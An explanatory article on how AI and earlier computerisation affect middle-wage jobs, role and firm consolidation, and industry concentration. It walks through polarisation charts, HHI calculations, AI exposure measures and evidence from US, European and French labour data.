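# AI, the Consolidation of Firms and Roles, and Middle-Tier Employment

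## What are middle-tier jobs, polarisation and consolidation?

Artificial intelligence (AI) may change how an economy divides work among people and firms, as well as how many people it employs. It could lead to fewer firms, fewer distinct roles and fewer middle-tier jobs. From the 1980s on, middle-paid occupations such as bookkeeping and machine operation shrank as a share of employment in many rich countries. The usual explanation is that computers took over routine tasks, which follow rules explicit enough for a programmer to write down. Generative AI, which produces text, code and images on request, can do many tasks that programmers could not reduce to such rules, so the earlier pattern may not repeat.

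### Three meanings of "middle-tier"

People use "middle-tier" for three different things. Middle-wage occupations rank near the middle by pay in a stated base year. Middle managers report to other managers and oversee supervisors or teams. Mid-career posts are jobs for people with several years of experience, between entry level and the most senior positions.

Middle-wage jobs, middle management and mid-career posts overlap less than their names suggest, and one can shrink while another grows. Suppose a bank replaces half its bookkeeping clerks with software and opens regional offices, each with a manager who supervises branch managers. It now has fewer middle-wage jobs and more middle managers. The opposite happens if an insurer cuts its regional managers and uses the savings to hire claims clerks. An accounting firm whose beginners work well with AI tools might employ more bookkeepers in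 total but fewer with ten years' experience, so a middle-wage occupation would grow while mid-career posts declined.

Evidence about one meaning of "middle-tier" may not apply to another. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own employer, which makes the AI model Claude, and found that it was hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions. This is a change in the experience mix of one unusual firm, and it provides almost no evidence about middle-wage work because software engineers are near the top of the American pay ranking.

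None of the three is the same as the middle class, which is usually defined by household income. *Job polarisation and the middle class*, a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers 18 member countries in which middle-skill occupations had lost share of employment. That loss had not reduced the share of households with middle incomes. The household share changed mostly because workers in a given occupation became more or less likely to live in a middle-income household.

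### What can consolidate

A task is a unit of work, such as drafting a report or checking an invoice. A role, or job, is the set of tasks that a firm assigns to one worker. An occupation is a statistical category of similar jobs, such as bookkeeping clerks. A firm is the business that employs the workers and sells what they produce. Most of the data are grouped by occupation, so they may not show changes in roles, because a firm can redraw its roles completely without any worker changing occupation.

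Consolidation can happen to roles, management layers or firms, and each can happen without the other two. At an insurer, for example, one employee might answer claimants' calls, a second check their documents and a third write the decision letters. If AI makes each step easy enough for one person to handle a whole claim, the insurer can merge the three roles into one, though it may still need three people to do that job. The insurer could also remove the managers between its team leaders and its head of claims, so that twelve team leaders report to the head instead of three managers. Or a rival could buy the insurer without changing the roles or management layers at either company.

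A firm can reorganise roles and shrink slowly by hiring fewer people instead of dismissing staff. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. Because the companies are Anthropic's customers, the interviews are a poor guide to how common such changes are, but they do show that these changes can happen.

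### How to build a polarisation chart

Job polarisation occurs when the employment share of middle-wage occupations falls while the shares of high-wage and low-wage occupations both rise. Occupational upgrading is a shift towards better-paid occupations in which the lowest-paid occupations also lose share. To tell them apart, economists rank occupations by pay in a base year, divide the ranking into groups, and compare each group's share of employment in that year with its share in a later year.

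Eurofound's *European Jobs Monitor*, a data series from the European Union agency that studies living and working conditions, is a good example of the method. Its unit is an occupation within a sector, such as clerks in financial services. Crossing 43 occupations with 23 sectors gives 989 possible cells, many of them empty, since banks, for example, employ few skilled farm workers. Eurofound ranks each country's cells by mean hourly wage and divides them into five groups, each with as close as possible to 20% of employment in the starting year. It then keeps every cell in its original group and adds up how many jobs each group gained or lost.

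Because the groups stay fixed, the chart tracks kinds of work, not pay. Clerks would remain in their original group even if their wages collapsed. Eurofound also ranks jobs by their holders' education and by a broader score for job quality, and a job can land in a different fifth in each ranking. The term "middle-skill jobs" can mislead because it refers to pay. The OECD defines these jobs as occupations in the middle of the occupation-wage distribution.

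Now take an economy of 100 workers in which the middle group falls from 40 to 32.

| Pay group | Base year | Later, if polarisation | Later, if upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 34 | 25 |
| Middle | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| High | 30 | 34 | 43 |

The middle loses eight workers in both cases, but the bottom gains four in the first and loses five in the second. So a report that "the middle is shrinking" doesn't show which of the two has happened, and they are very different futures for someone without a degree. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, draws this distinction for Europe from the 1990s to 2015. Of the four countries it covers, only the United Kingdom had enough growth in lower-skilled service jobs to count as polarised. In Germany, Spain and Sweden, the top fifth of occupations grew by more than the bottom three fifths combined.

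Some authors use the words more loosely. In *Job polarisation and upgrading! Recent evidence from Europe*, Otoiu, Titan and colleagues (2025) argue that polarisation and upgrading can occur together. By upgrading they mean a general shift towards high-skill jobs, which can happen while the middle does worst. Under the definitions above, the two cannot occur together in the same country and period under the same ranking, because the bottom group's share cannot both rise and fall.

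The middle group's share of employment can also fall while its number of jobs rises. If the economy of 100 workers grows to 150 and the middle's share falls from 40% to 32%, the middle grows from 40 workers to 48. With these shares, total employment has to grow by more than 25% for the middle to add jobs, because 32% of 125 is 40. In the EU, the bottom four fifths of jobs by pay, a group wider than the middle, lost share while growing in number. According to Eurofound, nearly 17 million more people were in work in 2024 than in 2011, and the top fifth of jobs accounted for 12.8 million of the increase. The other four fifths began with 80% of employment but gained only about 4 million jobs, roughly a quarter of the growth.

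The number of middle-skill jobs can fall without anyone being dismissed. The OECD distinguishes attrition, in which fewer young workers enter these jobs than older workers retire from them, from transitions, in which people switch to a different kind of work after their careers have begun.

### How to measure industry concentration

Industry concentration is the share of an industry's sales or employment held by its largest firms. The simplest measure, the top-firm share, is the percentage held by the largest firm, or by the largest four or twenty together. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) adds up the squares of every firm's percentage share, which gives larger firms disproportionate weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and an industry of very many tiny firms scores close to zero.

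An industry of four firms with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of sales has an HHI of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The table shows the results of two possible mergers, assuming the merged firm keeps all its customers.

| | Shares of sales (%) | Top-firm share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any merger | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 40% | 3,000 |
| Second and third firms merge | 50, 40, 10 | 50% | 4,200 |
| Third and fourth firms merge | 40, 30, 30 | 40% | 3,400 |

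A merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the HHI by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² exceeds *a*² + *b*² by that amount. The merger of the two smallest firms therefore raises the HHI, but it doesn't change the top-firm share. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture. That number is about 3.3 before any merger and 2.4 after the larger one.

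Neither measure uses information about occupations. If the merged firm keeps every employee in the same job, concentration jumps but the polarisation chart does not change. A firm that uses AI to sell more with the same staff raises its share of sales but not its share of workers, so a study's findings can depend on whether it measures concentration by sales or by employment.

### Two kinds of AI exposure measure

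To connect these changes to AI, researchers use exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Some scores are based on ratings of what AI could do, and others on records of what people use it for.

The standard exposure ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. They started from O\*NET, a US government database that listed 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. Human annotators, and separately GPT-4, judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes with no loss of quality. A task is directly exposed if a chatbot alone could do this, indirectly exposed if the model would need extra software built on top of it, and otherwise unexposed. The most used score, β, gives direct exposure a weight of 1 and indirect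 exposure a weight of one half. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, two directly exposed and four indirectly exposed, has a β of (2 + 4 × ½) ÷ 10 = 0.4.

The estimated share of exposed workers depends heavily on the half credit given for software still to be built. With no credit, the human ratings place about 3% of US workers in occupations with more than half their tasks exposed. With half credit the figure is 19%, and with full credit it is up to 49%. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) rebuilt the index with seven newer AI models as raters. They found that their main version counts more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 ratings depending on this weight, and concluded that no data can settle which weight to use. A headline such as "a fifth of workers are highly exposed" therefore rests partly on a convention.

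The other kind of measure starts from the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches anonymised Claude conversations to O\*NET tasks. In March 2026 Anthropic used it to build a score called observed exposure. A task counts only if it was rated feasible in the 2023 ratings and appears often enough in Claude's work-related traffic. Tasks that users hand over entirely get full weight, and tasks they do together with Claude get half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each takes. These scores are far below the ratings. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but observed exposure was 33%. Authorising drug refills, for example, was rated fully exposed, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it.

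Usage records have their own bias because Claude's users are not a representative sample of the workforce. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) report that computer and mathematical occupations generated 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business ones, but make up only 3.4% of US employment. They also ran the same employment regression many times, changing only the source of the usage data, and found that switching from Claude's consumer records to its business records reversed the sign of the estimated effect. An occupation can therefore score low because AI isn't useful to it, because its workers use another company's product, or because they don't use AI at all.

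### Why exposure is not job loss

AI can do a task in place of a worker, which is automation, or help a worker do it, which is complementary use. The 2023 ratings do not distinguish the two, as Eloundou and colleagues note in their definition of exposure. Anthropic (2026) tries to distinguish them using usage records. The June report of its Economic Index classes a conversation as automated when the user gives Claude an instruction and leaves it to do the task ("translate this document") or only sends back corrections. This classification covers only the conversation, so a first draft that a translator delegates to Claude counts as automation even if the translator keeps the job and spends the afternoon on a harder text.

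AI can also reduce employment when it complements workers. Suppose ten claims clerks handle 1,000 claims a month, and AI halves the time needed for tasks that fill half their day. Each claim then takes a quarter less time. If the number of claims stays the same, the insurer needs the equivalent of seven and a half clerks. If lower prices bring in a third more claims, it needs all ten. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) make the general point that the effect on employment depends on how much more customers buy when productivity rises, and on whether new tasks appear. Exposure scores don't include either factor.

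Another limit of usage records, Yin and Ogut point out, is that a worker displaced by AI no longer appears in them as a user in that occupation. The records are therefore better at capturing help given to people still working than at capturing replacement. People have also read too much into similar scores before. Anthropic notes that a prominent earlier study identified about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but most of those jobs maintained healthy employment growth over the following decade.

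## Why did computers replace work in the middle of the pay scale?

The theory of how computers changed employment is about middle-wage occupations and barely covers middle managers or mid-career posts. It replaced a simpler account in which new technology favours educated workers. In that account, technology keeps raising the demand for graduates while universities keep raising the supply, and graduates' pay rises relative to other workers' whenever demand grows faster than supply. The economist David Autor calls this the "education race" in a survey of the field, which the US research organisation Equitable Growth summarises in *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought on the impact*. The education race fits the rise in American graduates' relative pay, but it did not predict the fall in pay among Americans without degrees. Economists who used it also generally assumed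 that technology was advancing and did not measure it.

The theory that technology favours the educated also doesn't fully account for low-wage jobs. If it were correct, the least educated should lose the most, and employment should shift toward higher-paid occupations. This pattern, called occupational upgrading, did occur in Germany, Spain and Sweden. In the United States and the United Kingdom, though, low-wage occupations grew along with high-wage ones. A theory that ranks jobs on a single scale of skill can't easily explain why those in the middle did worse than those at the bottom.

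### Routine tasks and Polanyi's paradox

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) start from the fact that a computer carries out stored instructions that specify its action in every contingency. They trace this back to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from programs punched onto cards. They therefore distinguish routine tasks, which can be specified this way, from non-routine tasks. They also separate manual tasks from cognitive ones, which gives four combinations.

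| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line. Computers replace workers. | Driving through city traffic, cleaning a room. Computers have little direct effect. |
| Cognitive | Bookkeeping, connecting telephone calls. Computers replace workers. | Solving an unfamiliar problem, managing people. Computers make workers more productive. |

Machines had been replacing repetitive manual work since the Industrial Revolution. Computers added the ability to process information. Nineteenth-century technologies had created so much information that firms hired large numbers of clerks to handle it. Computers created even more, but they reversed this trend because they could also do the clerks' work.

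The non-routine column exists because people can do many things they can't explain. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell," and Autor later named this problem Polanyi's paradox. A cleaner knows that crumpled paper on the floor is rubbish and that crumpled paper on the desk may not be, but would struggle to write a rule that covers every such case. Programmers need such a rule to write code for the task, but AI systems that learn from examples don't.

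The boundary between routine and non-routine tasks was never completely fixed, even for conventional software. Autor and colleagues note that cash machines took over much of the work of bank tellers, although they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation. Firms can also simplify the surroundings until a task no longer requires judgement, for example by making sure every part reaches a factory machine in the same position.

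Routine work was in the middle of the pay scale partly because it took some training to learn. How much a job pays is a separate matter from whether a programmer can write down its rules, and depends partly on how many people could do the work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe how a job that requires less expertise draws more applicants and so pays a smaller premium. A bookkeeper has to calculate accurately and know the firm's procedures, which takes some schooling and training and so limits the number of applicants. But the procedures that a trainee bookkeeper studies also give a programmer a good start on writing the software. Nobody can write out the rules for cleaning and much care work, but most adults can learn these jobs quickly, so employers can fill them at low pay. Analysts and managers do work that is both hard to codify and hard to learn.

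Routine work and middling pay are only loosely related. Autor and colleagues list cashiers among the workers whose functions computers took over, but cashiers are badly paid. Electricians earn middling wages or better, though rewiring an old house is hardly routine.

### Which tasks go to computers

Economists usually write the theory as a comparison of costs, in a form that Daron Acemoglu and David Autor set out in 2011. Let *w* be a worker's hourly wage and *a* the amount of a task that the worker completes in an hour. Let *r* be the price of an hour of computing and *k* the amount of the same task that a computer completes in that hour. The firm gives the task to the computer when

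*r* / *k* < *w* / *a*.

The left side is the computer's cost per unit of the task, and the right side is the worker's. If nobody can write a program for the task, *k* is zero, and it makes no difference how far the price of computing falls.

Suppose a firm sells market reports and needs three tasks done: cleaning, data entry and analysis. A clerk enters 100 records an hour and a computer enters 1,000.

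| Task | Hourly wage | Worker's output per hour | Worker's unit cost | Computer's unit cost at $400 an hour | At $150 | At $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | $20 | 100 records | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.15 | $0.05 |
| Cleaning | $10 | 2 rooms | $5 | No program | No program | No program |
| Analysis | $50 | One fifth of a report | $250 | No program | No program | No program |

If data entry switches to computers once an hour of computing costs less than $200, the price may fall slowly for years without affecting the clerks, until it crosses that threshold and computers take over the whole task. Autor and colleagues cite an estimate that the actual price of computing power fell more than a trillionfold after adjusting for inflation.

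A clerk could try to keep the job by accepting lower pay. If computing costs $150 an hour, a clerk paid $15 an hour would cost the same per record as the machine. If computing costs $50 an hour, the clerk would have to accept $5 to match it. The cleaner earns $10, so the clerk would be better off working as a cleaner.

Autor and colleagues built the same mechanism into a model of a whole economy, in which output is

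*Q* = (*L*ᵣ + *C*)^(1−β) × *L*ₙ^β.

Here *L*ᵣ is labour in routine tasks, *C* is computer capital, *L*ₙ is labour in non-routine tasks, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much non-routine work matters. Because *L*ᵣ and *C* are added, employers won't pay a routine worker more than the price of computing that does the same work. Routine and non-routine work are multiplied, so cheaper routine work makes non-routine work more valuable, just as quick searches of past cases improve a lawyer's research.

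If β is one half, halving the price of computing halves the routine wage and doubles the non-routine wage. The economy then uses four times as much routine input for each unit of non-routine labour. All the extra routine input comes from computers, since workers are leaving routine tasks for better-paid ones. So an economy can process far more records with fewer people.

### When cheaper output saves jobs

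The cost rule determines who does a task, but not total employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, separate three effects. Displacement is the loss of work when machines take over people's tasks. The productivity effect is the extra demand for labour in the remaining tasks when production becomes cheaper. Reinstatement is the work created by new tasks in which people have the advantage over machines.

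Suppose each market report requires 1,000 records, ten cleaned rooms and one analysis. Before automation, a report takes ten hours of a clerk's time, five of a cleaner's and five of an analyst's, and costs $500. With computing at $50 an hour, data entry costs $50 instead of $200. The report now costs $350 and takes ten hours of labour instead of twenty. If the firm sets its price equal to its cost, the effect on employment depends on how many more reports customers buy at the lower price.

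| | Reports a month | Clerks' hours | Cleaners' and analysts' hours | Total hours | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | $50,000 |
| After, same sales | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | $30,000 |
| After, sales up by half | 150 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 | $45,000 |
| After, sales doubled | 200 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | $60,000 |

After a 30% price cut, sales have to double for total hours to recover. That could happen if thousands of small businesses wanted a report but couldn't afford one at $500, but it won't if the customers are a few large companies that each need one report a month. The clerks get no hours in any of the last three rows, so strong demand can maintain employment at the firm without saving the middle-wage job.

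Acemoglu and Restrepo track the wage bill, the total employers pay for labour, which equals value added multiplied by labour's share of it. In the example, labour's share falls from 100% to about 86% because $50 of every $350 now pays for computing. Value added would have to rise by a sixth to restore the original wage bill, which at the lower price means selling about 167 reports. The wage bill recovers sooner than hours do because the lost hours were paid less than the average remaining hour.

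A mediocre machine can be worse for employment than an excellent one. If computing had fallen only to $190 an hour, the firm would still have automated data entry and cut the same ten hours from each report. But the report would have cost $490, and hardly any product doubles its sales after a 2% price cut. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues use the term "so-so automation" for machines only slightly better than the people they replace. Acemoglu and Restrepo add that the danger is greatest when those people cost little to employ, because replacing them saves little.

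New tasks can replace some of the lost hours. If customers start paying for reports that stay up to date, and each one needs five hours of database maintenance, the labour per report rises to fifteen hours. Sales then have to rise by only a third to bring total hours back to 2,000. Computers did create new work, such as software development, database design and computer security, and added more specialised duties to older occupations such as administrative assistant. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, about half of employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed. But the new tasks may not suit the people who lost the old ones. A data-entry clerk, for example, may not be able to maintain a database.

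New tasks don't necessarily arrive as fast as machines take over old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the three decades before 2019, displacement in the United States was stronger than in earlier decades and the creation of new tasks considerably weaker. They infer both from changes in each industry's labour share that shifts in relative costs don't explain, so another cause of a falling labour share, such as weaker unions, could look like displacement. They do report, however, that their estimates correlate with separate measures of automation and new tasks across industries.

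### Why clerks' work gave way to low-wage services

In the 2003 model, people who leave routine work move into analysis and management, which accounts for the growth in high-paid jobs. Many clerks and machine operators could not make that move because the better-paid jobs usually required a degree, while cleaning, care and restaurant work were open to almost anyone. School-leavers who would once have started in an office or on a production line faced a similar choice, so much of the decline in routine work could have come from attrition, even if few clerks became cleaners.

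Customers' spending also favoured services. Cheaper products leave customers with money for other things, and as households get richer, they don't keep buying more cars and fridges at the same rate. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues draw on work by the economist James Bessen to argue that more of the extra income goes to services like health care. Much of the work in those services was work that computers could not do.

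Task models usually understate how hard it is to move to another job. The basic versions assume full employment, so a clerk who loses a job finds another immediately, perhaps at lower pay. In practice, workers may spend months unemployed, and some will stop looking.

Autor and David Dorn showed in 2013 that pay in low-wage jobs need not fall when former middle-wage workers move into them. Equitable Growth, by contrast, describes falling pay as part of the theory, because these workers crowd into jobs that technology has barely touched. In Autor and Dorn's model, computers make goods cheaper to produce, but an hour of cleaning still takes an hour. The effect on wages depends on how consumers respond. If they treat goods as a replacement for services, they buy more goods and service workers' wages fall behind. If they want services alongside their goods, they spend part of what they save on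 restaurants, cleaners and carers.

For services that consist almost entirely of labour, the average wage is roughly total spending divided by the number of workers. Suppose 40 service workers each earn $400 a week, so customers spend $16,000 a week. If ten former clerks join them, the average wage stays at $400 only if weekly spending rises to $20,000. The average wage rises despite the extra workers if spending exceeds $20,000, and falls if spending is lower.

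The 2003 study does little to explain the growth of low-paid work. In its data, the share of workers in occupations heavy in non-routine manual tasks fell in every decade from 1960 to 1998, although the decline slowed considerably after the 1960s. This may be partly because the study measured these tasks with a score for eye, hand and foot coordination, which suits truck driving better than care work. The job descriptions behind the score also had limited coverage of the service sector. The argument that computers indirectly expanded low-wage services relies mostly on later research.

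### What would count against the model

If cheap computing is the cause, industries that began with more routine work should have bought more computers. Autor and colleagues tested this in 140 US industries by comparing the routine share of each industry's tasks in 1960, when few firms used computers, with its computer use in 1997. An industry whose routine share was 10 percentage points higher ranked 19 percentage points higher in computer use. The result matched the prediction, but routine work accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between industries, so many other factors influenced which industries bought computers.

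The timing also mostly fits the theory that computers replaced routine work. Routine work was still growing in the 1960s. Routine cognitive work began to decline in the 1970s and routine manual work in the 1980s. The shifts were concentrated in industries that were computerising quickly, and they got larger each decade. However, analytic work was already increasing in the 1960s, so computers can't have started that trend, though it accelerated later.

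Autor and colleagues found a shift away from routine work at every level of schooling. This counts against a rival explanation, that routine work declined because more people went to university and fewer wanted clerical jobs. If that were the main cause, the decline should mostly disappear when comparing workers with the same education. Wages can also help test the two explanations. If workers were leaving routine jobs for better options, employers would have to pay more to fill them, whereas if computers were replacing workers, pay and employment in routine work should both fall relative to other work. Pay is a noisy guide, however, because the minimum wage and the strength of unions also affect it.

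The hardest test of the theory compares jobs with similar pay. The theory predicts that routine jobs should shrink even if they are badly paid, and that middle-wage jobs with little routine work should hold up. If middle-wage jobs declined equally whether or not they were routine, the cause would have to be something else about the middle of the pay scale, not computers. But the theory could still be right if low-paid jobs also shrank in some countries, because it is about which tasks machines take over, and how well those tasks are paid relative to others varies by country.

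## Did computerisation shrink middle-wage employment, and has that stopped?

Economists broadly agree that middle-wage occupations' share of employment fell in the United States and much of Western Europe as computers spread. They disagree about how much of the decline computers caused, and about whether low-wage occupations grew at the same time (polarisation) or not (upgrading). Nearly all of this research ranks occupations by pay, so it does not cover middle management or mid-career posts.

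### The case for polarisation

*Lousy and lovely jobs* (Goos and Manning, 2007) found that the highest-paid and lowest-paid occupations in Britain had both gained share of employment since 1975, which does not fit the theory that technology simply favours educated workers. The working paper version (Goos and Manning, 2004) sorted about 370 occupations by median wage into ten groups, each with a tenth of all workers in 1979. Over roughly two decades, the two best-paid groups grew most, the worst-paid group grew less, and the middle shrank. Care assistants, educational assistants and hospital ward assistants were among the ten fastest-growing occupations, as were specialist jobs in finance and business services. Clerical jobs and skilled manual jobs in manufacturing declined.

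Many of the new low-paid jobs were part-time, and women held a growing share of all jobs, so either change might have produced the pattern. Goos and Manning got similar results when they counted hours instead of workers and when they looked at men and women separately.

In American data, routine work was most common in the middle of the pay scale. Among the middle third of workers by occupational pay, 63% had jobs with above-average routine cognitive content and 58% had jobs with above-average routine manual content, both higher shares than in the bottom or top third. Still, more than a third of these middle-paid workers had jobs with below-average routine cognitive content.

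*Explaining job polarization* (Goos, Manning and Salomons, 2014) extended the finding to 16 Western European countries between 1993 and 2010. A 2010 Center for American Progress paper described the same pattern in the United States over the previous two decades, with office and factory jobs in the middle both contracting. Autor and Dorn's 2013 study compared American local labour markets from 1980 to 2005. Areas that had specialised in routine work adopted more information technology, and more of their less-educated workers moved into service jobs. This is better evidence about computers than a national trend, because a cause that affected every area equally could not explain the differences between areas.

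### Who stopped doing routine work

A polarisation chart doesn't show whether clerks became cleaners or whether they retired and new workers took cleaning jobs instead of office jobs. Researchers need records that follow the same people for years to tell the two apart.

*The Anatomy of Polarization* (Cerina, Dienesch and colleagues, 2026) summarises American studies of workers in routine jobs. In 2016, Guido Matias Cortes reported that routine workers who moved up into professional or managerial jobs came from the top of the routine pay range, while those who moved down into manual jobs came from the bottom. Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu later found that the main change was a fall in the rate at which people without work, especially the young and less educated, moved into routine jobs. Jaimovich and Siu also showed that routine job losses were concentrated in recessions and that the jobs did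 not return afterwards. These last two findings are consistent with employers cutting clerks in a recession and not replacing them in the recovery. However, the American surveys were too small or too brief to follow many careers closely.

Cerina and colleagues used French administrative records on about 1.9 million workers, covering 1984 to 2021. They sorted occupations by task into abstract jobs (managerial, professional and technical), routine jobs (clerical, supervisory and production) and manual jobs (including cleaning, driving and shop work). Routine jobs were in the middle by pay, at about one and a half times the manual average, while abstract jobs paid about three times that average. Among workers aged 25 to 64, the routine share fell only slightly from 69.0% in 1984 to 67.4% in 1993, then fell to 53.0% by 2021. Over the whole period, the abstract share rose from 13.7% to 26.4% and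 the manual share from 17.2% to 20.7%.

The number of routine workers changes only when people move between routine and other jobs, enter routine jobs from outside employment, or leave employment. The table shows how much each flow added to or subtracted from the routine share in an average year, after allowing for growth in total employment.

| Percentage points a year | 1984–1993 | 1994–2021 |
|---|---|---|
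| Net moves between routine and abstract jobs | −0.54 | −0.52 |
| Net moves between routine and manual jobs | +0.20 | +0.08 |
| Entries from non-employment, minus exits | +0.25 | −0.09 |
| Total change in routine share (rounded) | −0.09 | −0.52 |

Routine workers moved up into abstract jobs at almost the same rate in both periods. Before 1994, people arriving from manual jobs and from outside employment replaced most of them, but far fewer did so after 1994. The non-employment row changed by 0.34 points, about four fifths of the 0.43-point acceleration in the decline.

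This result is about why the decline sped up. Over the full period, entries and exits roughly cancel out, and moves between jobs account for the entire fall in the routine share. The 2007–09 crisis exaggerates the negative figure in the last column. Without those years, flows from non-employment contribute about nothing after 1994, so it is safer to conclude that they stopped adding to routine work than that they began to reduce it.

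The decline in routine employment came through reduced entry, since routine workers became less likely to leave employment. The share who left in a given year fell from 13.8% to 9.6%. Among non-employed people, the share who entered routine jobs fell from 22.5% to 16.4%, while the share who entered manual jobs rose from 7.2% to 8.8%. Cerina and colleagues estimate that if routine jobs had kept their earlier standing in hiring from non-employment, their share of employment would have fallen by 0.21 percentage points a year after 1994 instead of 0.52.

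Routine white-collar work grew from 34.8% of employment in 1984 to 42.0% in 1994, then fell to 34.7% by 2021. Routine blue-collar work shrank throughout, from 34.3% to 18.3%, but until the mid-1990s the growth in white-collar work hid this decline.

Cerina and colleagues conclude that the French data show no displacement of routine workers into manual jobs. More people moved from manual to routine jobs than the other way, including among those who spent a year out of employment in between. But these are net flows, and in an average year after 1994, 2.7% of routine workers did move into manual jobs, which may well have been a demotion. The check on people who spent time out of employment covers only one-year absences, and more than half of absences lasted longer. About 77% of the "entrants" to employment after 1994 had worked before, so some of the people who failed to get routine jobs may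 have been former clerks.

The decline in routine work mostly affected people without degrees. The routine share of their employment fell from 73.0% to 59.6%, while the manual share rose from 16.7% to 24.4% and the abstract share from 10.4% to 16.0%. Graduates' jobs hardly changed after 1994. Workers without degrees also made up 76% of the net movement from routine into abstract jobs, so they could still move up from routine work. But people without degrees who were out of work became less likely to get routine jobs, such as clerical ones.

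### Did the bottom really grow?

*The Polarization Myth* (Oesch and Piccitto, 2019) is the strongest European challenge to the claim that employment has polarised. It examines Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom between 1992 and 2015, ranking occupations by median pay, workers' education, social prestige and job satisfaction. Germany, Spain and Sweden show upgrading on all four measures. The United Kingdom shows polarisation by pay but upgrading on the other three.

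A few occupations explain the British result. Personal care work, which grew quickly, is in the bottom fifth of jobs by pay but the second-lowest fifth by education. Clerks who keep stock and transport records, whose numbers shrank, are in the second-lowest fifth by pay but the bottom fifth by education. Whether Britain gained "bad jobs" therefore depends partly on whether a care job that needs some training but pays very little counts as one.

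Oesch and Piccitto also criticise the three broad groups that Goos, Manning and Salomons used. The groups differ greatly in size and leave out farm workers, whose numbers were falling. The grouping also places service and sales workers below machine operators, although the international classification assigns both to the same skill level. This last objection matters less for a question about pay, since an assembler in a unionised factory can earn more than a nursing assistant with more training.

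Even so, the two sides largely agree that the middle shrank. Oesch and Piccitto's own figures for social classes show that production workers and office clerks made up a falling share of employment in all four countries.

| Share of employment, 1992 → 2015 (%) | Production workers | Office clerks | Personal-service workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 32 → 21 | 14 → 13 | 15 → 10 |
| Spain | 31 → 20 | 12 → 9 | 21 → 21 |
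| Sweden (from 1997) | 20 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 21 → 20 |
| United Kingdom | 21 → 12 | 16 → 10 | 15 → 16 |

For the bottom to grow, the share of personal-service workers, such as waiters and nursing assistants, would have had to rise substantially. It rose only in the United Kingdom, by one percentage point.

Much of the debate in the United States is about how jobs are classified. The Census Bureau revises its occupation codes every ten years, and the 2000 revision was so large that researchers could not match many occupations across it. But the main American household survey coded jobs for 2000 to 2002 under both the old and new systems. Hunt and Nunn (2019), in *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, used this overlap to remove the jump that the revision caused in the data. In the corrected series, the lowest-paid occupations gained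 share of employment only from 2002 to 2012. Lefter and Sand (2011), in *Job Polarization in the U.S.*, had already found that with consistent codes the 1990s looked much like the 1980s. Earlier work had treated the 1990s as the decade when polarisation began.

Hunt and Nunn also object to using an occupation's average wage to describe the people in it. In 1983, only three of 330 American occupations had average wages at or below the 10th percentile of workers' wages, so most badly paid people worked in occupations with higher averages. Hunt and Nunn instead divided individual workers into four equal groups by hourly wage in 1979, then adjusted the boundaries only for inflation. By 2018, the bottom group had shrunk from 25% of workers to 18%, and the top group had grown from 25% to 35%. The two middle groups together had shrunk only slightly, from 50% to 47%.

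This method groups workers by wage, whereas the occupation charts track kinds of work. If every worker got a 20% raise, people would leave the bottom wage group even though nobody had changed jobs. Hunt and Nunn partly address this by comparing wages with the median in each year. Wages above the median pulled away from it, while wages below it moved little by comparison, which is not polarisation either. The average also hides the fact that women moved up through the wage groups for most of the period, while men moved down in the 1980s.

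The objections therefore count more against the claim that low-wage employment grew than against the claim that middle-wage employment shrank. On the strictest reading of the American data, full polarisation lasted about a decade.

### Computers and the rival causes

Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz (2013), in *Assessing the Job Polarization Explanation of Growing Wage Inequality*, found that middle-wage occupations in the United States had been shrinking since at least 1950. They call this "upgrading" because most of the offsetting growth was in better-paid work, and they take no position on whether polarisation happened later. Computers were too rare in the 1950s to have started the decline.

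However, different jobs shrank at different times. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) reports that blue-collar production work fell as a share of jobs between 1940 and 1980, while clerical and administrative work grew. The clerical trend then reversed. Secretaries, typists and similar staff fell from 5.8% of American jobs in 1990 to 2.2% in 2024, and financial clerks, billing clerks and similar back-office staff fell from 2% to 1.1%. A steady decline in middle-wage employment as a whole can therefore include a sharp change in office work at about the time computers reached offices.

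Hunt and Nunn argue that their dates rule out computers as the common cause of polarisation and rising wage inequality, because computerisation began long before 2002. This is a good argument against the idea that computers expanded low-wage employment by pushing clerks into service jobs, but a much weaker one against the idea that they shrank middle-wage employment, which was already falling before 2002.

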